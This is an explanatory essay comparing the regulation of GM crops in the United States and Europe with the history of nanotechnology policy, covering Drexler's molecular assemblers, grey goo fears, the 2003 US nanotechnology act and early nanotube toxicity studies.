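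### One herbicide tolerance, made in two ways

Sulfonylurea herbicides can stay in the soil after a cereal harvest and damage the next crop. In the 1990s the University of Saskatchewan developed a flax called CDC Triffid that could survive them.

According to the FDA's *Biotechnology Consultation Note to the File BNF No. 000050* (1998), the developers took a gene for the enzyme from a mutant line of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories. A one-base change in this gene's DNA alters one amino acid in the enzyme, so the herbicide no longer blocks it. The developers moved the gene into flax with *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a bacterium that causes tumours in plants by inserting its own DNA into them.

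A breeder could try to get the same result without moving any genes, because flax has its own genes for this enzyme. The breeder would soak seeds in a mutagenic chemical, grow thousands of plants, spray them with the herbicide and keep any survivors. This mutant flax is hypothetical, but the method works in other crops. Tan, Evans and Singh (2006), in *Herbicidal inhibitors of amino acid biosynthesis and herbicide-tolerant crops*, report that researchers have found tolerant versions of the enzyme through selection or mutagenesis. American farmers were already growing sulfonylurea-tolerant soybeans bred this way in the 1990s.

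| Rules in the early 2000s | GM flax | Mutant flax |
|---|---|---|
| US plant-pest rules | Apply until the Department of Agriculture releases the plant from them | Do not apply |
| US food rules | Seller responsible for safety; developers normally consult the FDA | Seller responsible for safety |
| EU rules on release and sale | Risk assessment and official consent | Exempt |
| EU labelling from 2004 | Label and records | Nothing specific to the method |

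In the United States, the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) is responsible for plants. It regulated Triffid "because it contains gene sequences derived from a plant pathogen" (APHIS, 1999), not because it tolerated a herbicide. APHIS received the university's petition in December 1998, received no public comments, and released the flax from its rules the following May. The FDA had already finished its consultation. The developers had told it that the seeds contained 7.2 milligrams per gram of the natural compounds that can release cyanide, compared with 7.01 in the parent variety.

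The mutant flax would not have needed a petition, because the regulations defined genetic engineering as modification "by recombinant DNA techniques" (APHIS 2012). An engineered plant came under the rules if the source of the new DNA, the plant receiving it or the organism used to carry it belonged to a listed group of plant pests (APHIS 2011). *Agrobacterium* was on the list. So American practice depended on method too, although officials had justified it by the nature of the product. It even depended on the tool used to insert the genes. Scientists can also shoot genes into plant cells on tiny metal particles, and in 2011 the Department of Agriculture agreed that a herbicide-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass made this way, with no DNA from a plant pest, was outside its plant-pest rules.

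In Europe, the developer of the GM flax would have had to send a technical dossier to one country's authority, which had 90 days to reject it or forward it with a favourable opinion. Under the 1990 directive, other countries then had 60 days to object. If they could not settle an objection among themselves, the question went to a committee of national representatives. The breeder of the mutant flax did not have to go through this process and could register the seed like any other new variety.

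The two plants would differ slightly. Triffid also contained marker genes left over from the laboratory, including one for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin. The mutant flax would probably contain many random mutations besides the useful one, and neither system required anyone to look for them. A regulator can therefore learn something about the product from the method, but not enough to know which plant is safer.

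The United States and Europe differed just as much in how they treated plants after approval. APHIS's release of Triffid freed the flax and its offspring from the special rules for engineered plants. APHIS (1997) had also been simplifying its procedures for field trials as experience grew. In Europe, an approved plant stayed in the legal category. Applied Microbiology International explains that, under the 2001 directive, consent to sell is temporary and the company must apply to renew it.

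### The case for each system

Defenders of the American approach argue that a plant's risks depend on what it does and where it grows. The National Research Council's *Environmental Effects of Transgenic Plants* (2002) supports them on the science, finding that gene transfer creates no new category of risk compared with conventional breeding and that the method of production should not enter into the risk assessment. CAST, an association of agricultural scientists, quotes a similar 1987 statement from the National Academy of Sciences. CEQ and OSTP, the White House's environment and science offices, also reported that no approved biotechnology product had been associated with significant environmental harm.

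That record is reassuring, but it depends on how carefully officials looked. The National Research Council noted that APHIS relied on its own staff's judgement to assess most of the complicated risks, a method the council considered less rigorous than experiments or a panel of outside experts. *Enhancements Needed in GE Crop and Food Regulation in the U.S.* (Benbrook, 2016) describes the whole arrangement as "literally cobbled together" across three agencies. The bluegrass case suggests this description is fair, at least for the plant-pest rules.

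A good practical argument for the European approach is that developers always know whether they have used gene transfer, whereas a rule based on dangerous properties works only if somebody has thought of the right properties in advance. Checking a plant before release also makes sense if it might spread and nobody could recall it. *Assessing some of the regulatory approaches to transgenic plants* contains the general argument that screening products before sale would probably control risks better, though it may slow innovation. The exemption for mutagenesis is much harder to defend on these grounds, because a mutant crop that tolerates a herbicide could change farmers' spraying, and so affect wild plants, in much the same way as a GM crop that tolerates the same herbicide.

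Process-based and product-based rules are also less opposed than their supporters suggest. Officials can use the method by which plants were made to decide which ones to examine, then judge each plant by its traits. European assessors did roughly this, because the dossier had to cover the organism, the new trait and the place of release. The National Research Council also accepted public confidence as a reason, separate from hazard, for singling out GM crops. Keeping that confidence, its committee wrote, "almost certainly requires a focus on transgenic crops".

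### What Europe built on the category

By October 1998 the European Union had authorised eighteen GM products under the 1990 directive, but then approvals stopped. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and traceability (records that follow a product from farm to shop). Together they had 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, and 26 were enough to prevent the majority that an approval needed.

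The directive gave reluctant governments many opportunities to object, but the halt was a political choice that the law did not require. If ministers failed to act on a proposal within three months, the directive required the European Commission to adopt it, but the Commission did not push the pending applications that far.

The EU adopted the new rules in September 2003. Earlier labelling rules had generally applied only when modified DNA or protein remained in the food. Now sellers had to label anything made from a GM crop, with an allowance of 0.9% per ingredient for accidental traces. Refined oil from GM soya therefore needed a label even when it contained no detectable modified DNA. In May 2004 the Commission ended the halt in approvals by approving a GM sweetcorn for import after ministers had failed to agree.

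By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had taken the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general halt on approvals between June 1999 and August 2003, which caused undue delay. It also found that six member states had banned EU-approved products without basing the bans on an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not rule on whether GM food was safe or whether the EU was entitled to require approval for it. The EU could therefore keep its legal category for GM products and most of the associated rules.

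The panel's criticism of the national bans points to a mismatch in the European system. The rules ministers had chosen covered every GM crop, but governments could object only by claiming a risk to health or the environment. For *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues interviewed people who had helped to run the British system. A former chair of the committee that assessed releases recalled that approving one GM crop was easy, but that there was no way to add up the effects if every farmer grew such crops. Complaints about corporate control of food, or about GM food being unnatural, were also outside the committee's remit. Kearnes and colleagues argue that people therefore fought about safety when they often meant something else, and that official reassurance made them angrier.

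This is a convincing account of the British argument, but American regulators asked equally narrow questions without provoking comparable public opposition. The EU eventually accepted part of the point. Since 2015, its member states have been able to ban the growing of an approved GM crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without having to claim it is dangerous.

In 2003 American farmers planted about 43 million hectares of GM crops, while Spain, the only EU country with a substantial area, had about 32,000 hectares.

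The European category also affected farmers elsewhere. Canada had approved Triffid, a GM flax, but its flax growers feared losing their European customers and had the variety withdrawn in 2001. Some of it remained in the seed supply, and in 2009 inspectors found it in cereal and bakery products in Germany. FoodChain ID's *GM Flax FP967 (CDC Triffid) Test Now Available*, an advertisement for a laboratory test, explains that the EU tolerated no trace of the unauthorised flax and that Canada supplied about 70% of the flax used there. Businesses that sell such tests, and suppliers that have paid to keep GM and other crops apart, would lose money if the category disappeared, which helps to keep it in place.

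### Whether the framing caused the split

The United States and Europe diverged in two steps, for different reasons. Ministers chose the European trigger for regulation in 1990, so the food scares, supermarket bans and green environment ministers of the late 1990s cannot explain that choice.

Differences in existing law explain why the European Community wrote a new law and the United States did not better than differences in how officials described the danger, since both sides wrote about living things that multiply outdoors. US officials could stretch federal statutes on pesticides, plant pests and toxic substances. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the Commission looked in 1991 for Community product laws with a similar environmental assessment and found none. Member states were also starting to write their own laws, as Denmark had done in 1986, and ministers worried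 openly that different national rules would disrupt the common market. They would probably have wanted a new law however they described the risk. The earlier focus on recombinant DNA mattered more when they decided what the law should cover, because it had already provided a category they could use.

The trigger alone cannot explain the halt, because the EU approved eighteen products under it. Something else had changed by 1999. British supermarkets had sold clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes from 1996, and customers bought well over a million tins before sales collapsed.

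Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, probably explains the reaction of shoppers better than it explains the votes in the Council. In March 1996, after years of official assurances that British beef was safe, ministers admitted that the disease had probably infected people. The first large shipments of American GM soybeans reached Europe that autumn, when the public had little trust in official assurances about food. But Britain, which had by far the most cases of BSE, was not among the five governments that blocked approvals.

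Green parties had some influence on those votes. In June 1999, the French and Italian environment ministers were both Greens. But the Danish, Greek and Luxembourg governments included no Greens, and Germany, which had a Green environment minister, signed only a milder statement.

Supermarkets could do more than any single minister to keep GM crops off the market. The British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998 and its larger rivals soon followed, after which even an approved crop had few buyers. The supermarkets were responding to customers and campaigners, but the legal category made their promise much easier to keep. A shop can tell its suppliers to avoid GM ingredients because the law defines them and tests can detect them, but it would struggle to make the same promise about ingredients from crops bred by mutagenesis.

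The influence of farm and trade interests is visible mainly in the details of EU policy. Europe already produced more of many foods than it could sell, so its farmers had little to gain from higher yields and could benefit from obstacles to American maize. But livestock farmers needed cheap imported feed. The EU kept importing approved GM soya throughout the halt, and the 2003 rules did not require labels on meat or milk from animals fed on it. Protectionism explains the halt itself less well, because the halt also hurt European seed companies with GM crops awaiting approval.

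A dispute over beef suggests that wider political and legal habits mattered as well. From 1989 the European Community banned imports of meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and in 1998 it lost a WTO case over the ban. The United States and Canada also brought that case, and the two sides argued about precaution and scientific evidence much as they did over GM crops, although the cattle were not genetically engineered. Europe might well have fought over GM crops even under a product-based law.

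The beef dispute doesn't explain why Europeans objected to some herbicide-tolerant crops and not others. Varieties bred by mutagenesis attracted little attention for years. French campaigners eventually went to court over them, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018) limited the exemption to long-established methods of mutagenesis. Until then, most of the opposition had been to crops regulated under the rules ministers adopted in 1990. The law may have directed opposition toward those crops by requiring public approval and a label for them. But many people may find it more disturbing to move a gene between species than to alter a plant's own genes, in which case the same intuition could have produced both the law and the opposition.

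## Nanotechnology: how fear of self-replicating machines affected research funding

The debate over GM crops was about plants that existed, but the first danger of nanotechnology to reach a wide public came from a self-replicating machine that nobody had built then or has built since. No government passed a law against such machines. If the fear had any effect, it was on which researchers received public money.

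### What Drexler proposed

In 1981 K. Eric Drexler, then at MIT, published a technical paper proposing that scientists design proteins and use them to build other molecular machines. His 1986 book for general readers, *Engines of Creation*, took the idea much further. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, successive generations of these machines would lead to "assemblers", microscopic devices able to "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". People could use them to make cheap spacecraft or repair diseased cells. Drexler later renamed the technology molecular manufacturing, because many other scientists had begun to call their own work nanotechnology.

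Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. An assembler would instead hold one reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, leaving it little chance to react elsewhere. A diagram in Baum's *Nanotechnology* (2003), a feature in *Chemical & Engineering News*, shows how a device might add carbon to an object this way. The device pushes a carbon-bearing molecule against the surface until they bond, twists it 90 degrees to break one of the bonds holding the carbon to the tool, and pulls away to break the other.

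A single assembler would be too slow to be useful. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so an assembler that placed a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to build an object of that weight. Drexler therefore needed enormous numbers of assemblers, and in 1986 the obvious way to get them was to have assemblers copy themselves, as bacteria do. In the book's example, a replicator copies itself in 1,000 seconds, so after ten hours the population has doubled 36 times, to about 69 billion. Within two days, if the raw materials lasted, the copies would outweigh the Earth.

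Self-replication made the technology look both useful and frightening. In "Engines of Destruction", a chapter of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that tough replicators might escape and outcompete living things, a scenario that became known as grey goo. Drexler opposed a ban on the research, arguing that it would only drive the work underground or abroad. *Engines of Creation* recommended sealed laboratories and assemblers that could make only approved products. Drexler also thought the danger of abuse made it imperative for the United States and its allies to pursue the research vigorously.

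### How the image spread

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, accepted Drexler's description of the harm but proposed the opposite remedy. In an essay in *Wired* in April 2000, he urged scientists to give up research that could lead to self-replicating machines. Michael Crichton used the idea in his 2002 novel *Prey*, in which a swarm of tiny predatory machines escapes from a laboratory in the Nevada desert. In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo and wanted scientists to discuss the risks. The prince wrote the following year that he had never used the phrase and did not believe that self-replicating robots would devour the planet, but by then his name was firmly linked to it.

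Drexler's safeguards were much less suitable for a headline or a thriller than grey goo was. By 2003, many people who knew about grey goo had probably never heard that Drexler, who coined the term, wanted more research.

### A field defined by size

While this image was spreading, officials were building a research programme around a different idea of nanotechnology. *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005) traces the programme's origins to Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic science outside medicine. In the mid-1990s Roco tried to rid the subject of exaggerated claims and make it a national priority. President Clinton adopted the plan in January 2000 as the National Nanotechnology Initiative.

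The Initiative defined nanotechnology mainly by size. It covered work at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometres that used the new properties materials have at that size and involved control at the atomic scale. A chemist making sunscreen powder with 50-nanometre grains could apply for funding, and so could a physicist etching very small circuits. The definition did not exclude Drexler's assembler, whose parts would also be small enough, but agencies could spend the whole budget without funding any work towards one. If officials had defined the field by Drexler's goal of programmable machines that build products molecule by molecule, most of the eventual recipients would not have qualified.

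McCray reports that federal agencies spent $115 million on nanotechnology in 1997, and that Congress approved about $465 million for 2001, 72% more than the year before. The request for 2004 was $849 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), its report on a bill to put the programme into law.

Whatever officials thought of grey goo, they had good political reasons to define the field broadly, because a broad programme would have far more beneficiaries than one to build an assembler. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize, told Congress in 1999 that the money would support small research groups rather than one or two giant laboratories. Senator Trent Lott of Mississippi liked the prospect of research centres in states that usually received little federal science money.

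The promoters still borrowed from Drexler's vision when it suited them. In 1998 Neal Lane, soon to be Clinton's science adviser, told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that might repair themselves. Adam Keiper, writing in The New Atlantis in 2004, argued that politicians believed they were funding Drexler's revolution, and quoted a congressman who looked forward to "an age of self-replication". Keiper probably overstates this, since many members of Congress had heard about faster computers, cancer treatment and competition from Japan, any of which could have justified their vote.

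### The study that disappeared from the 2003 act

In 2003 Congress nearly ordered an official study of whether Drexler's machines could work. On 9 April the House Science Committee held a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology, and the witnesses included Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute. Representative David Wu proposed a study of feasibility and Representative Brad Sherman proposed one of safety, and on 1 May the committee added both to a nanotechnology bill by voice vote. The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19.

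The table compares the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* with Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which President Bush signed on 3 December 2003.

| | House bill | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | Molecular manufacturing, including a timetable and research agenda if it proved feasible | Molecular self-assembly |
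| Safety study | Covers self-replicating machines, their release, and the spread of molecular manufacturing | Covers self-replicating machines and their release |
| Money authorised | About $2.4 billion for 2004–2006 | About $3.7 billion for 2005–2008 |

Self-assembly means that molecules arrange themselves, as two matching strands of DNA do when they pair up in water. Scientists already knew this was possible, so the new wording replaced an open question with one that, as Keiper complained, they had largely answered.

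The change was deliberate. Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* reports an account of it by Nathan Tinker of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies in the field. Tinker said that in the autumn of 2003 the Alliance's leaders had told Senator John McCain's staff that the House bill contained a troublesome section on molecular manufacturing and self-replicating machines. His account is unusually direct evidence of lobbying because it comes from the group that lobbied.

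It is less clear why they objected. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* reports that the Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, said neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". Companies selling products such as stain-resistant trousers also had an obvious reason to avoid being associated with fears of global catastrophe. Yet the final act kept self-replicating machines, the most alarming item, in the safety study, which suggests that legislators were not trying to hide grey goo from the public. They did remove the possibility that the government's own scientific advisers would call molecular manufacturing feasible and propose a research agenda for it.

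### Drexler and Smalley

On 1 December 2003, two days before Bush signed the act, Chemical & Engineering News published four letters between Drexler and Smalley. People often treat this exchange as the moment when mainstream scientists rejected molecular manufacturing. The letters can't have caused the change in the act, because both houses of Congress had passed the final text by 20 November, but Smalley had been making similar arguments in public since 2001.

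Smalley had objected that an assembler would need tiny fingers to hold every atom in a reaction. The fingers, made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit into the space, and atoms might stick to them. In the first letter Drexler replied that no proposal had included such fingers. An assembler would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours without being held. He added that enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, also work without fingers.

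Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but raised a new objection. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so they can't make anything unstable in water, and no living thing makes a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He asked Drexler to identify any enzyme-like chemistry he had in mind that worked without water.

Drexler answered that molecular manufacturing would not use enzymes. A factory would move molecules with conveyors and positioning devices, and could prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Groups of atoms around the reaction site could perform some of the functions of water or an enzyme in a cell. If a step gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or choose a different product to make.

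In the last letter, Smalley compared this to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. The molecules would react, but usually in the wrong way, because the atoms have to move along a precise path in many dimensions. Smalley suspected that the reactions a machine could control by position alone would make "a very, very short list".

The real technical dispute was over the length of that list. Drexler won the argument about fingers, which Smalley more or less abandoned. Smalley was also wrong to say that enzymes work only in water, since chemists had known since the 1980s that some work in other liquids. But his last point was good, because Drexler's advice to choose another reaction helps only if enough reliable reactions exist. The letters describe no experiment showing that enough exist, and Smalley had no experiment or calculation to show otherwise.

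Smalley then wrote about the effect on the public: "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston, who had written essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek". Nearly half of the students who wrote the 30 best essays assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of those students were deeply worried about them.

These essays are weak evidence about children in general, because someone had picked them from hundreds of entries. They are even weaker evidence of Drexler's influence, because the students could have got the idea from *Prey*, published the year before. But Smalley's accusation shows how closely he connected the science with the fear. Drexler's first letter quotes an earlier remark by Smalley: "We should not let this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream scare us away". Smalley had added that the National Nanotechnology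 Initiative should go forward.

The magazine also had some influence on how people saw the dispute. Kaplan and Radin argue in *Bounding an emerging technology* (2011) that journalists helped turn a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposed camps, and that this affected policy and research agendas. A chemist who thought that a few of Drexler's reactions might work, and wanted to test them, had no obvious side to join. Yet Smalley told Drexler that his own interest in nanotechnology began when he read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991.

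### Removing the replicators

In June 2004 Drexler tried to separate molecular manufacturing from grey goo in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper he published with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarises their argument that factories that don't replicate themselves would be simpler and more efficient than swarms of free-moving assemblers, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require.

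The output of such factories could still grow exponentially. Drexler had told Smalley that a desktop factory could make the parts for another desktop factory. But the factory would follow instructions from a computer and use chemicals that people supplied. A workshop full of machine tools can also make more machine tools, and people don't worry that those will spread out of control. Drexler wanted people to imagine a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a printer.

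The paper did little to restore the proposal's reputation. It appeared six months after the act became law, and its argument that the machines would stay on a desk was unlikely to persuade chemists who thought such machines could not control enough reactions. Britain's Royal Society cited a paper by Phoenix and Drexler in its report on nanotechnology that July, but found no evidence in peer-reviewed work that such machines were possible.

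Drexler called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" but admitted that physical law did not rule out runaway replication. He also warned that people might use molecular manufacturing to make powerful weapons. This was an awkward message to give the public. An Australian newspaper reported that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology, then described a far more serious danger two sentences later. Drexler wished he had given the problem a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

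### The 2006 review and later funding

The National Research Council examined Drexler's proposal in four pages of its 2006 review of the Initiative, even though Congress had dropped the request. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that later investigated the field, reports that the reviewers identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. However, they wrote that a real factory's possible reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". They recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to something scientists could test.

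This review makes the deletion of 2003 look less decisive, because Drexler lost a longer study devoted to the question but still got an official hearing. The review's recommendation had little effect on spending. In 2010 Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even for the basic experiments the reviewers wanted. Open Philanthropy found that the 2015 federal budget included more than $1.5 billion for the Initiative but no focused effort on atomically precise manufacturing, Drexler's newer name for the goal. The Department of Energy later funded a few small projects under that name, including work on patterning silicon atom by atom with microscope tips, but they were far from producing a desktop factory.

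### Whether fear kept the money away

Drexler, quoted by McCray, says the Initiative's leaders neglected his goal because "public concern regarding its dangers might interfere with research funding". Keiper tells a similar story, in which researchers with modest aims used the excitement about Drexler's vision to get money and then shut him out. The Alliance's lobbying and Smalley's remarks about fear and funding fit this account. The Foresight Institute also concedes that grey goo was a "major impediment" to scientists taking the proposal seriously, because they didn't want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible. This plausibly describes how scientists feel, although the Institute would naturally rather blame the image of grey goo than the underlying idea.

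The order of events suggests that the public scare didn't play a large role in the exclusion of assemblers. By 1991, *Science* was already reporting scorn for Drexler among researchers, one of whom called the subject "nanoreligion". Roco was planning a programme without assemblers by the mid-1990s. Clinton announced the programme three months before Joy's essay appeared, and McCray found no direct evidence that the essay affected the congressional debate that summer. The scares of 2000 to 2003 may have reinforced the exclusion, but they didn't start it, and the total budget kept growing throughout.

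In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011), Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, rejects the idea that anyone hijacked the field. He points out that precision engineering, semiconductor physics, the chemistry of fine powders and several other subjects were well established before politicians took up nanotechnology. Once the new label brought money, researchers in all of them had a reason to adopt it. Drexler's 1986 book, by contrast, gave laboratories few specific details to work on. Jones also argues that the machines in living cells are poor evidence that engineers could shrink ordinary gears and conveyors to the size of molecules. Cells' machines depend on the conditions at that scale, where surfaces stick together and water molecules constantly knock everything about.

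Jones's account better explains where the money went, but it doesn't fully explain why none of it paid for exploratory experiments. Agencies often fund speculative work, and by 1992 Drexler had published *Nanosystems*, a technical book with far more detail than *Engines of Creation*. A determined programme manager could have found something in it to test.

Replying to Keiper in 2010, Jones estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, and said that the American quarrel hardly mattered in China, Korea or Japan. Yet nobody in those countries built an assembler either. In Britain, Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, won funding for relevant experiments, and for that reason IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* doubted that American politics was the main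 obstacle. Moriarty later told Open Philanthropy that molecular manufacturing would probably work with only a limited range of materials, a milder version of Smalley's short list. The lobbying campaign in Washington can't easily explain the lack of progress in Japan, although the comparison is imperfect because other governments partly copied the American programme and *Prey* was available abroad.

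Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, suggests a third explanation. He compares molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors will revive them. In both cases, enthusiasts appealed to the public before they had done much technical work, and they dismissed the scientists in the nearest established field. Those scientists, chemists in Drexler's case, responded by keeping them out. If this is right, grey goo was part of the problem, but making extravagant promises without experiments would have caused trouble even if Drexler had never mentioned a danger.

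Muehlhauser is very uncertain about this, and says doubts about feasibility might entirely explain the slow growth of both fields. His caution is justified, because two disappointing fields are not enough evidence that early publicity causes failure. Some successful fields may have had just as much of it. Roco's colleagues also made extravagant promises to the public, in a brochure about shaping the world atom by atom, and received billions in funding. Unlike Drexler, they had products that already worked and the backing of respected laboratories.

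Doubts about the science are probably the main reason molecular manufacturing received so little money. The doubts predate the public scare, reviewers repeated them after it, and they also applied in countries without the American quarrel. However, nobody has published a generally accepted refutation of molecular manufacturing, and a proposal can look hopeless partly because nobody has funded the experiments. Fear of grey goo most likely deprived Drexler of an official study and some willing collaborators, and perhaps of a small experimental programme.

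Such a programme would not have threatened anyone's budget. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly, which is $15 million a year, or 1% of the Initiative's 2015 funding. If the Initiative's leaders were protecting something in 2003, it was more likely their reputation than their funding.

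## Nanotechnology after 2003: particle toxicity and the fear of another GM food controversy

By 2003 many people working in nanotechnology worried more about public reaction than about runaway machines. The European halt on new GM crops was still in force, and scientists, officials and investors were asking whether nanotechnology would be "the next GM". Few people had heard of nanotechnology, so there was no public controversy, but the fear of one still influenced laws, research budgets and official inquiries.

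### The next GM

The chemist Vicki Colvin, who directed a centre at Rice University on nanotechnology's environmental effects, warned at a House Science Committee hearing in April 2003 that GM food had gone from "wow" to "yuck" in the public's eyes, and that nanotechnology could do the same unless scientists studied its risks early. Journalists also linked nanotechnology to GM food. When the ETC Group, a small Canadian campaign organisation, criticised nanotechnology in January 2003, Semiconductor Digest (2003) introduced it as a group that had helped "quash" GM products in Europe and Africa.

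Kearnes and colleagues describe an earlier case of regulators borrowing from older technologies. In the 1980s, European governments took their methods for assessing GM crops from the nuclear and chemical industries, a habit the researchers call fighting "the last war".

Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, doubted that nanotechnologists had understood the GM food controversy. *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (Rip, 2006) describes their beliefs about the public as folk theories, generalisations that people act on although nobody has checked them properly. Richard Jones summarises three of them in *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*: that the public always moves from "wow" to "yuck", that every technology goes through a cycle of hype, disappointment and steady progress, and that the public is already frightened. Rip found that nanotechnologists worried about public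 fear far more than surveys justified, and called this "nanophobia-phobia". Many of them expected a film of Michael Crichton's *Prey* to set off a backlash, but no studio has released one.

*Nanophobia-phobia* (2006), a blog post about Rip's paper, reports one of Rip's main objections, that GM organisms had critics from the start. The history of recombinant DNA supports this, since the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was holding angry hearings on it twenty years before GM soybeans reached Europe. The public did not start out generally delighted and then turn against the technology.

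The mistaken theory still had consequences. In June 2003, two months after newspapers reported Prince Charles's worries, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. According to the foreword to HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering Report* (2005), ministers wanted regulation that "will address public concerns" while letting the technology develop. Corporate Watch (2004), a group critical of big companies, claimed that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had simply wanted to "park" the controversy. Either way, ministers were responding mainly to a controversy they expected.

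### From replicators to particles

The ETC Group had first called for a moratorium in *No Small Matter!* (2002), which asked the heads of state meeting in Johannesburg that summer to halt commercial production of new nanomaterials while the world assessed them. It cited researchers from Rice, who had reported at a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) meeting in March 2002 that nanoparticles accumulated in the livers of laboratory animals and could enter living cells. One of them, Mark Wiesner, wondered whether carbon nanotubes were the best thing since sliced bread or "the next asbestos". Nanotubes are rolled-up sheets of carbon, a few nanometres wide and often thousands of times longer, so they look rather like asbestos fibres. Wiesner thought they posed little threat for the moment because they clumped together, but chemists were trying to separate them, since single fibres are more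 useful.

The group also found a gap in regulation. Titanium dioxide is a white powder that blocks ultraviolet light, and grinding it to the nanoscale makes it transparent, which sunscreen buyers prefer. The US Food and Drug Administration had decided that the transparent version was only another grade of an ingredient it had already approved, because its rules depended on the chemical's identity, regardless of particle size. The ETC Group suspected that companies would call such materials novel to get a patent but familiar to avoid a safety test.

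ETC Group broadened its campaign with *The Big Down* (2003), which asked who would control nanotechnology, set its research agenda and benefit from it. Three months later, the group's *Size Matters!* (2003) returned to safety, citing two new studies of lung damage in mice.

No government adopted the moratorium, and the industry's first response was hostile. Greenpeace's British branch published a fairly mild report in July 2003 that did not call for a moratorium, and the president of the NanoBusiness Alliance called it "industrial terrorism". Sherwood Boehlert, the chairman of the House Science Committee, dismissed such critics as "on the extreme", but two years later he was asking for more money for research on the risks.

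Rip and van Amerom, in *Emerging de facto agendas surrounding nanotechnology*, date the change to May 2004, when the insurer Swiss Re published a report comparing nanotubes with asbestos. They write that the balance had shifted "irreversibly" after that. Munich Re, another large insurer, had raised vaguer concerns in 2002 but attracted little attention. By 2004 there were toxicity studies to cite, and insurers who had paid enormous asbestos claims were hard to dismiss as enemies of technology.

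So asbestos was as important a precedent as GM food. Nanotechnologists feared a public reaction like the one to GM food, while insurers feared that the material itself would prove harmful, as asbestos had. The anthropologist Chris Toumey had anticipated this kind of choice between precedents. In *Narratives for Nanotech*, Toumey argues that people predict reactions to a new technology by telling stories about an old one, and that they pick different stories depending on which features they think essential.

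Framing the risk as particle toxicity suited almost everyone in the debate. Toxicologists could test particles at several doses and inspectors could measure them in workshop air, but neither was possible with grey goo. Companies could accept some safety research without giving up their products. By July 2004, even the ETC Group had distanced itself from grey goo. Images of the field changed more slowly. In *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*, Nerlich (2018) recalls that tiny robots still dominated them in 2005, whereas a later search of a science picture library also found many particles and nanotubes.

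### What the nanotube experiments found

In the earliest animal study, researchers gave guinea pigs soot containing nanotubes and found no inflammation or change in breathing after four weeks. However, *Reviewing the Environmental and Human Health Knowledge Base of Carbon Nanotubes* points out that they had not examined the lung tissue for damage. In a follow-up, they gave guinea pigs 12.5 milligrams of one of six kinds of nanotube. After 90 days, all six kinds had caused inflammation and granulomas, which are knots of immune cells that form around material the body can't remove. Some animals also had mild scarring.

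In another study, researchers put nanotubes into rats' lungs through the windpipe and compared the effects with those of equal doses of quartz, a dust known to damage lungs. Quartz caused lasting inflammation and scarring that worsened with the dose. The nanotubes caused only temporary inflammation, followed by granulomas, which did not increase with the dose. This was odd, because more of a toxic substance normally does more harm. The researchers suspected that their method had caused the result, since putting nanotubes into the lung in liquid can leave lumps that an animal would never breathe in. They recommended an inhalation study.

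Their suspicion was reasonable. *Antimicrobial Nanotubes*, a recent review, describes an experiment in which well-separated nanotubes caused granulomas or scarring when researchers put them into animals' windpipes, but not when the animals inhaled nanotubes. The early studies therefore showed that nanotubes could be hazardous, but not how much risk a worker faced.

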